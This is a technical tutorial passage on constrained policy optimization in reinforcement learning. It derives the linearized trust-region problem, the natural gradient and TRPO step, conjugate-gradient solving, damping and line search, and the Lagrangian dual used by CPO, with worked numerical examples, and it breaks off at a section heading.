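# Computing the constrained policy optimization step: the linearized trust-region problem and its dual

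## What a constrained policy update has to compute

Constrained policy optimization (CPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that improves a policy's reward in small steps while holding an expected cost under a fixed limit. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduced it to train neural networks that control simulated robots. The aim was to keep behavior close to safe throughout training and not only at the end. At each step, the algorithm solves a small optimization problem. It looks for the change to the network's parameters that gives the highest predicted reward while keeping the predicted cost within its limit and the new behavior close to the old.

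### The Circle task

One of the original test tasks shows all the parts of the problem. In Circle, a robot moves on a flat plane and earns reward for running around a large circle, but only a strip much narrower than the circle is safe. For the simplest robot, a point mass, the circle has radius 15 and the strip reaches 2.5 units to either side of the center. There are no walls. The robot can run out of the strip freely, and every time step it spends outside adds a cost of 1. The reward at each time step is

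reward = (distance from center × speed around the center) / (1 + |distance from center − 15|)

so a fast run on the circle itself pays best, and straying one unit from it roughly halves the reward. The two aims conflict: only about 11 percent of the circle's circumference lies inside the strip. The best safe path turns off the circle and follows the strip's straight edges. Researchers still use the task. Safety-Gymnasium's *Circle*, a version in a current benchmark suite, has two boundaries at level 1 and four at level 2, and its reward depends on speed around the center without the extra factor of distance.

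A policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each state. The point robot's state is nine numbers and its action is two. Its policy is a bell curve over actions, centered on the output of a neural network with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units. The policy's roughly 2,800 adjustable parameters form a vector θ. The return J(π) of a policy π is the expected sum of rewards over a run, where a discount factor γ, here 0.995, makes each time step count slightly less than the one before. The expected cost J_C(π) is the same sum with costs in place of rewards, and the cost limit d is the largest value it may take. For the point robot d is 5, or roughly five time steps outside the strip in a run of 50 to 65. Achiam and colleagues also added a learned estimate of the robot's chance of leaving the strip within the next five steps to the cost, which makes the limit stricter than that.

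Circle is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which consists of states, actions, a distribution over starting states, transition probabilities, a reward function, and one or more cost functions with a limit for each. Its solution is the policy with the highest J(π) among those with J_C(π) ≤ d. The limit applies to the average cost over runs, so a policy can satisfy it and still have some runs whose cost is far above d. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) treats this as a defect for safety work and limits the probability of a high-cost run instead, within the same stepwise scheme.

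A simpler approach would subtract a fixed multiple of the cost from the reward and maximize the difference, but a suitable multiple is hard to choose. When Achiam and colleagues tried this on the Circle task with a four-legged robot, policies trained with a multiple of 1 incurred very high costs, while those trained with a multiple of 5 never learned to earn any reward. CPO instead takes the cost limit as input and recomputes a suitable multiple at every step.

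### Surrogates and the trust region

Ideally each update would move from the current policy π_k to the best nearby policy that meets the limit:

maximize J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d and distance(π, π_k) ≤ δ

J_C(π) is unknown for a policy π that has not yet run, and the available data come from π_k. For the point robot, one batch holds 50,000 time steps, and testing each candidate directly would take another batch of about that size. Estimating J_C(π) from another policy's data instead is a hard statistical problem.

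CPO replaces both unknown quantities with surrogates, estimates that use only data from π_k. They rest on the advantage A(s, a), which measures how much better action a is in state s than the current policy's average action there, counting all later rewards. An exact identity links two policies: the difference in their returns is 1/(1 − γ) times the average advantage of the new policy's actions, averaged over the states that the *new* policy visits. The surrogate keeps this formula but averages over the states that the *old* policy visits. For cost, with A_C the advantage computed from costs, it reads

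L_C(π) = J_C(π_k) + 1/(1 − γ) × E[A_C(s, a)], with s from π_k's visits and a from π

The recorded actions also came from the old policy π_k, so each one is weighted by π(a|s)/π_k(a|s) in the average. An action that is twice as likely under the candidate policy π as under π_k gets a weight of 2.

Suppose the candidate policy steers outward more often when the robot is near the edge of the strip. The surrogate includes the extra cost that follows from those actions at the recorded positions, but it leaves out that the robot will then reach positions farther out, where the candidate's choices may be worse. This omission hardly matters for small policy changes. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) point out in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* that the reward surrogate has the same value and gradient as the true return at the current policy. The cost surrogate matches the true cost in the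 same way. For larger changes, the surrogate and the true value can differ more. Achiam and colleagues bound the resulting constraint violation, but at their settings the bound is about 5,600 times the largest average cost advantage in any state, which is too loose to predict the violation in practice.

The update therefore needs a limit on how far the policy moves. CPO measures the change by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for two distributions p and p′ over actions is the average of log p(a) − log p′(a) when actions are drawn from p. It is zero when the distributions agree and positive otherwise. CPO averages the divergence over the states that the current policy visits, and the trust region is the set of policies for which this average is at most δ. Schulman and colleagues' theory required a bound on the divergence at every state, which would mean one constraint per state,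 so they bounded the average as a heuristic. They could run both versions only on cart-pole balancing, where training was somewhat slower with the bound at every state.

With these replacements the update becomes the surrogate problem:

maximize E[A(s, a)] subject to L_C(π) ≤ d and average KL divergence ≤ δ

### From the surrogate problem to a line and an ellipse

One batch is now enough to estimate everything in the surrogate problem, but the problem is still nonlinear in thousands of parameters. Since δ is small, CPO solves an approximation. Let x be the step, or change in θ, and let g and b be the gradients of the reward and cost surrogates with respect to θ, both at the current policy. Let c = J_C(π_k) − d be the constraint gap. If the point robot's current policy has an expected cost of 4.2 against its limit of 5, then c = −0.8. To first order, the step changes the reward surrogate by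 gᵀx, and the predicted gap becomes c + bᵀx.

A first-order approximation of the KL divergence would be useless, because it is zero. *A Unified Perspective on Natural Gradient Variational Inference with Gaussian Mixture Models* (2022) gives the expansion term by term. Take one state, where the action probabilities are p(a) before the step:

- The zeroth-order term is the average of log p(a) − log p(a), which is 0.
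- The first-order term is −xᵀE[∇log p(a)]. Since p∇log p = ∇p, the expectation equals the gradient of the sum of all the probabilities. That sum is always 1, so its gradient is 0.
- The second-order term is −½xᵀE[∇²log p(a)]x, and this one survives.

The first-order result also follows without algebra. The divergence is never negative and equals zero at x = 0, so x = 0 is a minimum, and a smooth function has zero gradient at its minimum.

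Averaging the second-order term over states gives ½xᵀHx, where H is the Fisher matrix, the matrix of second derivatives of the average KL divergence at the current policy. H also equals the average of ∇log π(a|s) ∇log π(a|s)ᵀ over the current policy's states and actions. For example, if the action follows a normal distribution with fixed standard deviation σ, the policy's only parameter is the mean. When the step shifts the mean by m, the KL divergence is exactly m²/(2σ²), so H is 1/σ². With δ = 0.01, the value Achiam and colleagues used, the mean can move by at most about 0.14σ. One update can therefore shift the actions of a nearly deterministic policy much less than those of a very random one.

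The linearized problem, in the form used from here on, is

maximize gᵀx subject to c + bᵀx ≤ 0 and ½xᵀHx ≤ δ

We maximize reward and keep cost low, and c is negative when the current policy meets its limit. Published versions differ in their signs and constants. In *LOCU*, a method for problems with several limits, Lim and Yoo (2026) write the same cost constraint with the slack −c on the right-hand side. Achiam and colleagues minimize gᵀx and bound xᵀHx by δ, without the factor ½, in the appendix that derives their closed-form solution. Replacing g by −g and δ by 2δ converts formulas from that appendix to the form used here.

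The second expression for H shows that xᵀHx is an average of squares, so it is never negative. It can be zero if some change in the parameters leaves every action probability unchanged. To rule this out, the derivations assume that H is positive definite, and in practice implementations add a small constant to its diagonal. The problem is then convex, and the trust region is an ellipsoid.

With two parameters, we can draw the problem. The current policy is at the origin, and the trust region is an ellipse around it, narrow in directions where a small parameter change alters behavior a lot and long in directions where it alters behavior little. The equation c + bᵀx = 0 defines a line perpendicular to b, and the permitted steps lie on one side of it. If the line misses the ellipse, every step in the ellipse is permitted when c is negative, and none is when c is positive. If the line cuts the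 ellipse, only the steps on one side of the cut are permitted. The solution is the permitted step in the ellipse that goes farthest in the direction of g.

Let H be the diagonal matrix with entries 4 and 1, and let δ = 0.5. The ellipse then reaches 0.5 along the first axis and 1 along the second. With g = (2, 1) and no cost limit, the best step is about (0.35, 0.71) and the predicted reward gain is 1.41. A cost limit with b = (0, 1) and c = −0.5 requires the second coordinate to be at most 0.5. The best step then becomes (0.43, 0.5), where the line on which the second coordinate equals 0.5 meets the edge of the ellipse, and the gain falls to 1.37. Shortening the original step until it met the limit would give a gain of only 1, so the best step has to change direction as well as length.

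### Multipliers and the dual problem

With 2,800 parameters, we can't read the answer from a drawing. Duality makes the calculation manageable by replacing the search over steps with a search over Lagrange multipliers, one for each constraint. A problem with one variable shows how this works.

Maximize 6z − z² subject to z ≤ 2. Without the limit the best choice is z = 3, with value 9. With it, the best is z = 2, with value 8. Now drop the limit and charge a price ν ≥ 0 for each unit by which z exceeds 2, with a refund for each unit below. The new objective is the Lagrangian,

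6z − z² − ν(z − 2)

and ν is the Lagrange multiplier. For a fixed ν the maximum lies at z = 3 − ν/2, and its value is D(ν) = 9 − ν + ν²/4. This can never be less than 8. At any permitted z the charge is zero or a refund, so the Lagrangian there is at least as large as the original objective. Every price therefore gives an upper bound on the answer: ν = 0 gives 9, ν = 1 gives 8.25 and ν = 4 gives 9 again. The dual problem is to find the price with the lowest bound. Here it is ν = 2, where D(ν) = 8 and z = 2, so the dual problem has delivered both the value and the solution of the original one.

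The bound is not always exact, but Boyd and Vandenberghe's *Convex Optimization* gives the usual guarantee. Under Slater's condition, the bound is exact for a convex problem if some point satisfies every inequality strictly. (The book covers minimization, so its bounds come from below.) For the linearized problem with c < 0, the zero step is such a point. Two other facts from this theory matter for CPO. First, a constraint that holds strictly at the solution has a multiplier of zero. If the limit were z ≤ 5, it would not affect the choice of z = 3, and the optimal ν would be 0. Second, where the optimal value varies smoothly with the limit, the multiplier is the rate at which loosening the limit improves that value. Moving the limit from 2 to 2.01 raises the best value by about 0.02, which is 0.01 times ν.

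The policy problem has two Lagrange multipliers, λ for the trust region and ν for the cost limit. Each is the rate at which the best predicted reward gain grows as its limit is loosened. In the ellipse example, λ is about 1.15 and ν is about 0.42, so raising the cost limit by 0.01 would add about 0.004 to the predicted gain. The dual of the full problem also has only these two unknowns, however many parameters the network has.

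### One update in order

Achiam and colleagues' algorithm repeats the same sequence until training ends:

1. Sample. Run the current policy and record states, actions, rewards and costs.
2. Estimate. Compute g, b and c from the batch, along with a way to multiply vectors by H. The full matrix for the point robot would have nearly eight million entries, so the algorithm never builds it and relies on conjugate gradients, an iterative method that needs only such products.
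3. Solve. If some step in the trust region meets the linearized limit, find the multipliers and from them the step x. If none does, use a recovery step that only lowers cost.
4. Check. Evaluate the surrogates and the KL divergence at the proposed policy, this time without the linear and quadratic approximations, and shorten the step until they pass (a backtracking line search).
5. Accept. Add the step to θ and start again with fresh data.

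The check in step 4 catches errors from the linear and quadratic approximations. Because it uses the same batch as the estimates, it cannot catch sampling error in that batch, or the error that arises because the surrogate ignores the new states that the new policy will visit. Those errors can be detected only in the next batch, when the algorithm measures c again, and a step predicted to be safe may turn out to have broken the limit.

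## 2001 to 2015: the trust-region step without cost limits

Without the cost limit, the linearized problem is

maximize gᵀx subject to ½xᵀHx ≤ δ

Researchers had solved the trust-region problem without cost limits before CPO existed. The direction of the solution dates from 2001, and the rule for its length from 2015. CPO reuses both, along with the numerical methods that make them practical to compute for a neural network.

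### The natural gradient

The simplest way to improve a policy is to step along the plain gradient g. In *A Natural Policy Gradient* (2001), Kakade objected that the units of such a step do not match. If a parameter is a length in meters, its derivative is in reward per meter, so adding a multiple of the derivative to the parameter requires an arbitrary conversion. Measuring the same parameter in centimeters leads to a different updated policy.

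Steepest ascent finds the largest gain among steps of a fixed small length, so the result depends on how we measure length. If the squared length is xᵀx, the best direction is g. Kakade used xᵀHx instead and obtained H⁻¹g, the natural gradient. *Revisiting Natural Gradient for Deep Networks* (Pascanu and Bengio, 2013) derives the same direction by fixing how much KL divergence each step may cause.

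In the earlier example, H is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, g = (2, 1), and the natural gradient is (0.5, 1). If we measure the first parameter in units ten times smaller, its value becomes ten times larger, its derivative falls from 2 to 0.2, and its entry in H falls from 4 to 0.04. The first component of the natural gradient is then 0.2/0.04 = 5 in the new units, which is still 0.5 in the old ones. The first component of the plain gradient is 0.2 in the new units, which is 0.02 in the old ones instead of 2.

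The same cancellation works for any smooth, invertible change of parameters θ = ζ(γ). Let J be the matrix of derivatives of ζ. In the new parameters the gradient is Jᵀg and the Fisher matrix is JᵀHJ, so the natural gradient is

(JᵀHJ)⁻¹Jᵀg = J⁻¹H⁻¹g

Multiplying by J converts this back to the old parameters and gives H⁻¹g. This conversion is exact only if ζ is affine (a linear map plus a constant). *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (Martens, 2014) shows that for other maps, the two updates differ by an error that shrinks with the square of the step. For example, if an update raises a policy's standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.55, the matching update to its logarithm gives 0.553. If the update instead raises it to 0.75, the matching update gives 0.82. The natural gradient is therefore independent of the parameterization only to first order, which is one more reason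 to keep steps small.

In Kakade's smallest experiment, the plain gradient took about ten million times longer than the natural gradient to reach the best policy. Staying in state i gives a reward of 1 per time step, staying in state j gives 2, and moving between them gives none. At first the policy is in i 80 percent of the time. The plain gradient weights learning at each state by the time spent there, so the policy learns to stay in i faster than it learns to stay in j. It then visits j less often, which slows learning at j further. The share of time in j fell from 0.2 to 10⁻⁷ before the policy recovered. The natural gradient avoids this slowdown because H contains the same weights, so H⁻¹g cancels them. In Tetris the plain gradient did poorly, though on a board of half the height it eventually caught up with the natural gradient.

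In another of Kakade's experiments, on a simple control task, rescaling the parameters still changed the natural gradient's learning curves somewhat. Kakade attributed this to the weighting of H by visited states, but that does not fit Martens's result, since rescaling is a linear map and the visited states depend only on the policy. A more likely cause is that Kakade added about 10⁻³ times the identity matrix to H at every step.

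### The length of the step

The natural gradient is only a direction. Kakade left the step size as a number for the user to choose, and Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), the 2015 algorithm of Schulman and colleagues, computes it from δ at each update. Duality gives both the direction and the length. With a multiplier λ for the trust region, the Lagrangian is

gᵀx − λ(½xᵀHx − δ)

At λ = 0 it has no maximum unless g is zero, because nothing limits the step. For λ > 0, setting the derivative with respect to x to zero gives g = λHx, so x = H⁻¹g/λ. Write q for gᵀH⁻¹g. At this x the predicted gain gᵀx is q/λ and the predicted divergence ½xᵀHx is q/(2λ²), which makes the dual function

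D(λ) = q/(2λ) + λδ

A large λ makes the second term large and a small λ the first. The minimum is at λ = √(q/(2δ)), and substituting it into x gives the TRPO step:

x = √(2δ/q) H⁻¹g

Slater's condition holds here too, so the dual value equals the best predicted gain, √(2δq). In the example, q = 2 and δ = 0.5, which give the step (0.35, 0.71) and the gain of 1.41 found earlier.

Under this formula, doubling δ raises the predicted gain by only 41 percent. Multiplying all rewards by ten leaves the step unchanged, because H⁻¹g and √q both grow tenfold. With a fixed λ, the step would grow tenfold and its predicted divergence a hundredfold. The size of g also changes during training, so no single λ keeps the divergence steady.

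Some published versions have an error in the constant. *Lagrangian Duality in Reinforcement Learning* (Pasula, 2020) gives the step above as the analytic solution but states the bound as xᵀHx ≤ δ, without the ½. The correct factor for that bound is √(δ/q).

### Multiplying by H without building it

The formula requires H⁻¹g. For a network with 10,000 parameters, H has 100 million entries, or 400 megabytes at four bytes each. Filling it from 50,000 states takes on the order of 10¹² multiplications, and a direct solve takes about 3 × 10¹¹ operations. Every update requires a new H. Modern hardware could manage this, but storage grows with the square of the parameter count. With a million parameters, H would have 10¹² entries, or four terabytes.

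Multiplying H by one given vector v is much cheaper. Since H consists of second derivatives, automatic differentiation can produce Hv in four steps:

1. Compute the average KL divergence between a frozen copy of the current policy and the policy with parameters θ. Its value at the current parameters is zero.
2. Differentiate it with respect to θ. The resulting gradient is also zero at the current parameters, but the program keeps it as a function of θ.
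3. Take the dot product of this gradient with v, which gives a single number.
4. Differentiate that number with respect to θ. The result is Hv.

In the earlier example of a normal distribution, H is 1/σ². If the current mean is θₖ, the gradient of the divergence at a mean θ is (θ − θₖ)/σ². Multiplying this by v gives v(θ − θₖ)/σ², and the derivative of that with respect to θ is v/σ², which equals H times v.

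Schulman and colleagues describe a second method that uses the structure of the policy. The network turns a state into the parameters of an action distribution, such as the two mean actions of the point robot. Let J now be the matrix of derivatives of those outputs with respect to θ, and M the Fisher matrix with respect to the outputs alone. Differentiating the divergence twice gives JᵀMJ plus a term with the second derivatives of the network. That term is zero because the second derivatives are multiplied by the first derivative of the divergence, which is zero at the current policy. So H is the average of JᵀMJ over states.

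For one state of the point robot, Jv contains two numbers, the amounts by which the change v would shift each mean action. Multiplying by M divides them by σ². Multiplying by Jᵀ is backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients in neural networks. Martens describes the same sequence as a linearized forward pass, a multiplication by the small matrix and a backward pass. Schulman and colleagues judged double differentiation slightly less efficient, since it also processes the second derivatives that cancel, but possibly much easier to program. Two open-source libraries, garage and SB3-Contrib, use double differentiation. With either method, computing one product takes about as much computation as one gradient.

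Neither method depends on which actions the policy sampled. A third method averages the outer product of ∇log π(a|s) with itself over the recorded actions, and in Schulman and colleagues' tests it led to a similar rate of improvement. Martens's warning about a similar-looking matrix, the empirical Fisher, does not apply to this average, because the recorded actions are drawn from the policy, whereas the empirical Fisher uses labels from a training set.

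### Conjugate gradient

Conjugate gradient (CG) uses these products to solve Hy = g by minimizing ½yᵀHy − gᵀy, whose minimum is at y = H⁻¹g. Steepest descent on this function zigzags when H has both large and small eigenvalues, repeating earlier directions. Shewchuk explains in a 1994 tutorial that CG avoids this repetition because any two of its search directions p and p′ satisfy pᵀHp′ = 0, so a step along one does not undo the progress made along another.

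The algorithm keeps an estimate y, a residual u = g − Hy and a search direction p:

1. Start with y = 0, u = g and p = g.
2. Compute z = Hp. This is the only line that uses H.
3. Set α = uᵀu / pᵀz, the distance along p at which the function is lowest.
4. Replace y by y + αp.
5. Compute the new residual, w = u − αz.
6. Set β = wᵀw / uᵀu.
7. Replace p by w + βp, which makes the new direction satisfy the condition above, and replace u by w.
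8. Return to line 2, unless the residual is close to zero or the iterations have run out.

The conjugate gradient method (CG) stores only a few vectors. After k iterations, its estimate y of H⁻¹g has the smallest error, measured in the H-norm, of any linear combination of g, Hg, …, Hᵏ⁻¹g. In exact arithmetic, CG reaches the solution in at most as many iterations as there are parameters.

Let H have rows (4, 1) and (1, 3), and let g = (1, 2). The last column below is gᵀy, the current estimate of q.

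| Iteration | p | z = Hp | α | y | New residual | gᵀy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) | (6, 7) | 5/20 = 0.25 | (0.25, 0.5) | (−0.5, 0.25) | 1.25 |
| 2 | (−0.4375, 0.375) | (−1.375, 0.6875) | 0.364 | (1/11, 7/11) | (0, 0) | 1.364 |

Between the two iterations, β is 0.3125/5 = 0.0625. The second estimate is exact because there are only two parameters. For δ = 0.01, the TRPO step is √(0.02/1.364) × (1/11, 7/11), or about (0.011, 0.077), and its predicted gain is 0.165.

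CPO runs the same procedure again with b in place of g, and once more for every further cost limit.

### Stopping early, damping and subsampling

A network with 10,000 parameters could need 10,000 iterations for an exact answer, but Schulman and colleagues stopped after 10 and found that more did not speed up learning. After one iteration y is a multiple of g, so the step follows the plain gradient, and each further iteration turns it toward the natural gradient. The residual is always perpendicular to y, so yᵀHy equals gᵀy and the scaled step has a predicted divergence of exactly δ no matter when the iterations stop. Stopping early therefore reduces only the predicted gain, and the loss can be small. In the example, stopping after one iteration gives the step (0.032, 0.063) and a predicted gain of 0.158, about 96 percent of the best.

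Damping replaces H with H + κI, where I is the identity matrix and κ is a small positive number. It matters most where H is nearly zero. For example, if a policy chooses between two actions and takes one of them with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), its Fisher matrix is the single number p(1 − p), which is about 0.001 when p is 0.001. Dividing by such a small number produces a huge step. Martens argues that shortening the whole step is too crude, because it also shrinks the components that were already sensible. Damping mainly shrinks the components along directions with small eigenvalues. With κ = 0.1, it shrinks the component of H⁻¹g by 2 percent along a direction with eigenvalue 4, and by 99 percent along a direction with eigenvalue 0.001.

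*Accelerating Natural Gradient with Higher-Order Invariance* (2018) points out that as κ grows, the direction turns toward the plain gradient and comes to depend on the parameterization. Its experiments add a multiple of H's diagonal instead of the identity, so that at least rescaling individual parameters doesn't affect the result.

Damping also shortens the step. When a program uses the damped matrix in the length formula too, as garage and SB3-Contrib do, it enforces ½xᵀHx + ½κxᵀx ≤ δ. In the CG example with κ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the predicted divergence drops to 0.0097, 3 percent below δ. A step entirely along a direction with eigenvalue 0.001 shrinks from length 4.47 to 0.45 and uses only 1 percent of the allowed divergence. The default κ is 0.00001 in garage and 0.1 in SB3-Contrib, so the same δ can allow quite different changes in behavior.

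Subsampling saves computing time. With 10 iterations, the products with H would take more than 90 percent of the work of an update. Schulman and colleagues computed them on a tenth of the states, which brings their total cost down to about that of one gradient. The gradient itself still uses the full batch. (SB3-Contrib's subsampling option thins the data for the gradient and the line search as well.)

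Estimating H from fewer states adds noise to H and therefore to the step direction. The estimate may also miss some directions in parameter space. Each state of the point robot contributes two mean actions, so 1,000 states give a matrix of rank at most 2,000, too few for 2,800 parameters. Some parameter changes then appear to cause no divergence, and only damping limits them. The step length is also noisy, because δ now bounds the divergence on the sampled states, and the average over the full batch may be higher or lower.

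A step can achieve close to the best possible gain even if its direction is inaccurate. Bhattacharjee, Campbell and Shome (2026), in *The cost of useful natural gradient updates*, estimated natural gradients for a two-parameter model from samples. At one sample size, only 32 percent of the directions met a strict accuracy target, but steps with lengths set by the exact KL divergence still achieved 99.5 percent of the best possible gain on average. Although the model is tiny, the result supports Schulman and colleagues' choice to estimate H from few samples.

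### Why the step needs a line search

Errors in step length are more serious. H is the curvature of the KL divergence at the current policy, and the formula assumes that this curvature stays the same over the whole step. Martens and Grosse, in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (2015), trace the problem to the definition of the natural gradient as the best direction for an infinitesimal move. A method can therefore follow it reliably only for a short distance.

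For the earlier policy that takes one of its two actions with probability 0.001, the formula without damping and with δ = 0.01 gives a step of 4.47 in θ. If the step makes that action more likely, its probability rises to 8 percent and the true divergence is 0.079, nearly eight times the limit. If the step makes the action less likely, the true divergence is only 0.0035. The quadratic model predicts 0.01 in both cases.

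TRPO therefore treats the computed step as a first proposal. The backtracking line search works as follows:

1. Try the full step x.
2. Compute the surrogate and the average KL divergence at the new parameters.
3. If the surrogate has improved and the divergence is within δ, accept the step.
4. Otherwise multiply the step by a fixed factor below 1 and try again.
5. If every attempt fails, keep the old policy.

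CPO adds a test of the cost surrogate to line 3. With a factor of 0.8, the search in the two-action example rejects steps of 4.47, 3.58 and 2.86 and accepts 2.29, which has a divergence of 0.0066. The search can only shorten a step, so when the formula gives a step that is too short, part of the allowed divergence goes unused. SB3-Contrib and garage both use a factor of 0.8. SB3-Contrib tries up to 10 steps and garage up to 15, so the shortest steps they try are 13 and 4 percent of the original.

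Bhattacharjee and colleagues constructed a much worse case, a distribution over four outcomes in which the best one is extremely rare. Even along the exact natural gradient, the quadratic model's step was more than 450 times longer than any permitted step, and its divergence was about 8,600 against a limit of 0.1. Either library's search would stop long before it had shortened such a step enough. Better estimates of g and H would not help, because the construction includes pairs of distributions with the same gradient and Fisher matrix for which no single step length works well for both. The missing information is the probability of the rare outcome. When that probability is p, any method, including a line search, needs a number of samples that grows as 1/(pε²) to come within a fraction ε of the best gain.

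The line search is also subject to sampling error, since it measures the divergence on a finite batch. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this on the last layers of an image classifier and a text classifier, with a divergence limit of 0.01 and 16,384 sampled inputs. They counted a step as successful if it respected the true limit and achieved at least 75 percent of the best gain. Steps that stopped exactly where the sampled divergence reached the limit succeeded only about half the time, because the sampled boundary lay beyond the true one in about half the trials. Aiming for 90 percent of the limit raised the success rate to 99.5 percent for images and 93.8 percent for text. In a separate simulation with many samples, the average overshoot was only about 0.004 percent of the limit, so frequent violations need not be large. Backtracking by a factor of 0.8 often leaves some margin by accident,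 as in the two-action example, but a full step that passes the first check may leave almost none.

### TRPO's settings and results in 2015

Schulman and colleagues trained three simulated robots that move in a plane, with δ = 0.01 and 200 updates each. These experiments are now mainly of historical interest, but they are the original evidence for the parts of the method that CPO adopted. The figures below are for the version that learns from ordinary complete runs, as CPO does.

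| | Swimmer | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy parameters | 364 | 4,806 | 8,206 |
| Simulated time steps per update | 50,000 | 1 million | 1 million |
| Computing time in minutes | 5 | 35 | 100 |

In the most informative comparison, Schulman and colleagues replaced TRPO's KL limit with a fixed multiplier, as in Kakade's method. They tried multipliers spaced by factors of three and kept the one with the best final result. Over five runs per task, this version did well on cart-pole balancing and the swimmer but never learned to move the hopper or the walker forward, while TRPO learned all four tasks. This is good evidence for recomputing λ at every update, though it comes from only four small problems.

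The evidence for the line search is weaker. None of the variants compared isolates its effect, and the only support is the researchers' remark that, without it, the algorithm occasionally took large steps that ruined the policy. The researchers also trained policies with 33,500 parameters to play seven Atari games from screen images. Each run took about 30 hours on a 16-core computer, and TRPO beat earlier methods on only some of the games. With one run per game, these results show that the computation scales to networks of that size but give little evidence of how reliably the algorithm learns.

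## 2017: adding cost limits and passing to the dual problem

The TRPO step ignores costs. In 2017 Achiam and colleagues added cost limits to the same trust-region problem, and they stated the result for any number m of limits. Limit i has its own constraint gap cᵢ and cost gradient bᵢ. With the gaps in a vector c and the gradients as the columns of a matrix B, the problem is

maximize gᵀx subject to c + Bᵀx ≤ 0 and ½xᵀHx ≤ δ

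where every entry of c + Bᵀx must be at most zero. With three limits, the point robot's B would have about 2,800 rows and 3 columns.

### Deriving the dual

The derivation follows the one for the TRPO step, with an extra price for each cost limit. Charge νᵢ ≥ 0 for each unit by which the predicted cost exceeds limit i, and λ ≥ 0 for each unit by which the predicted divergence exceeds δ. The Lagrangian is

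gᵀx − νᵀ(c + Bᵀx) − λ(½xᵀHx − δ)

Collecting the terms that contain x turns it into

(g − Bν)ᵀx − ½λxᵀHx − cᵀν + λδ

For fixed prices with λ > 0, this expression is largest where its derivative with respect to x is zero, which means g − Bν = λHx. The best step at those prices is therefore

x = (1/λ)H⁻¹(g − Bν)

Now substitute this x back. Write Q for (g − Bν)ᵀH⁻¹(g − Bν). The linear term equals Q/λ and the quadratic term subtracts Q/(2λ), which leaves the dual function

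D(λ, ν) = Q/(2λ) − cᵀν + λδ

Multiplying out Q separates the multipliers from the gradients:

Q = q − 2rᵀν + νᵀSν, with q = gᵀH⁻¹g, r = BᵀH⁻¹g and S = BᵀH⁻¹B

The vector r has one entry per limit, and S is an m × m matrix. With a single limit, both are scalars, written r and s. The dual problem is to minimize D over λ > 0 and ν ≥ 0. Substituting the minimizing λ and ν into the formula for x gives the step.

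In the ellipse example, H has diagonal entries 4 and 1, δ = 0.5, g = (2, 1), b = (0, 1) and c = −0.5. This gives q = 2, r = 1 and s = 1, so

D(λ, ν) = (2 − 2ν + ν²)/(2λ) + 0.5ν + 0.5λ

Setting the derivative with respect to ν to zero gives ν = 1 − 0.5λ, and doing the same for λ gives λ² = 2 − 2ν + ν². Solving these two equations gives λ ≈ 1.155 and ν ≈ 0.423. The step is then (0.43, 0.5) and the dual value is 1.37, matching the step and gain found from the drawing.

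The vector g − Bν is the gradient of a penalized reward, which is the reward surrogate minus the cost surrogates weighted by ν. CPO's step is thus the TRPO step for this penalized reward, and solving the dual problem gives the penalty weights ν. When no cost limit affects the solution, ν is zero and the two algorithms take the same step.

The formula for x fails if the best λ is zero, meaning the cost limits alone limit the gain. This requires g to equal Bν exactly, for example when there is one cost and the reward gradient is a positive multiple of its gradient. Gradients estimated from samples in thousands of dimensions practically never satisfy this equality.

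### When the dual gives the right answer

Slater's condition again guarantees that the lowest bound is exact. Lim and Yoo note that, with several limits, the zero step satisfies this condition when the current policy's costs are strictly below all of them. Stanford's *Convex optimization problems*, lecture slides that accompany Boyd and Vandenberghe's book, give a less demanding version in which linear inequalities need not hold strictly. The guarantee therefore still holds when a policy is exactly at its limit. It also holds when the policy is above its limit, provided that a step strictly inside the trust region brings the predicted cost back to the limit.

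In the borderline case, the cost limit only touches the trust region. In the ellipse example, setting c = 1 requires the second coordinate to be at most −1, so the only allowed step is (0, −1), with a gain of −1. Choosing the best ν for each λ gives a dual value of 1/(2λ) − 1, which approaches −1 as λ grows. The bound is exact in the limit, but no finite multipliers attain it, so the program has no optimal multipliers to put into the formula for x. With c = 1.1, no step is allowed, and the dual value decreases without bound as λ grows. A solver given such a problem will return very large multipliers or an error.

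Programs therefore check for an allowed step first. *Deep adaptive dynamic programming for nonaffine nonlinear optimal control problem* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2019), which presents a method for controlling vehicles with known dynamics, computes the smallest trust-region size that still allows a step meeting all the limits. This size is the largest value of cᵀν − ½νᵀSν over ν ≥ 0. For c = 1.1 in the example, it is 0.605, which exceeds δ = 0.5, so the check fails. CPO then uses its recovery step instead.

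Because H is assumed to be positive definite, the Lagrangian is strictly concave in x whenever λ > 0, so exactly one step maximizes it for each choice of the multipliers λ and ν. If instead some direction v had Hv = 0 and g − Bν had a component along v, moving along v would raise the Lagrangian without bound, because the quadratic term would not change, and the dual function would be infinite. This cannot happen with exact expectations, because a direction that changes no action probability changes neither the reward surrogate nor the cost surrogates. It can happen when a program estimates H from fewer states than the gradients, and damping then prevents it.

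S can be singular even when H is positive definite. This happens, for example, when two limits have the same cost gradient. Many combinations of multipliers can then be equally good, but they all give the same step, because x depends on ν only through Bν.

### In what sense this is a quadratic program

Lim and Yoo, like many others, describe methods of this kind as solving a quadratic program, a problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. The original problem over x has a linear objective and a quadratic constraint, so it is not a quadratic program. The dual is a quadratic program only when λ is fixed. Then D is a convex quadratic function of ν, and the only constraints are ν ≥ 0.

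The dual is not quadratic in λ and ν jointly, because the term νᵀSν/(2λ) divides by λ. It is still convex, because the Lagrangian is linear in the multipliers for any fixed x, D is the maximum of these linear functions over all x, and a maximum of linear functions is always convex. Any local minimum is therefore global, but a standard quadratic-programming solver can't handle the problem in this form.

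One remedy is to eliminate λ. For fixed ν, the best value is λ = √(Q/(2δ)), by the same calculation as for the TRPO step. What remains is to minimize

√(2δQ) − cᵀν over ν ≥ 0

The square root is the gain of a full trust-region step on the penalized reward. The other term corrects for how far the policy is below or above the limits. With one limit, the expression depends on a single variable, and Achiam and colleagues give the solution in closed form.

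### From thousands of unknowns to m + 1

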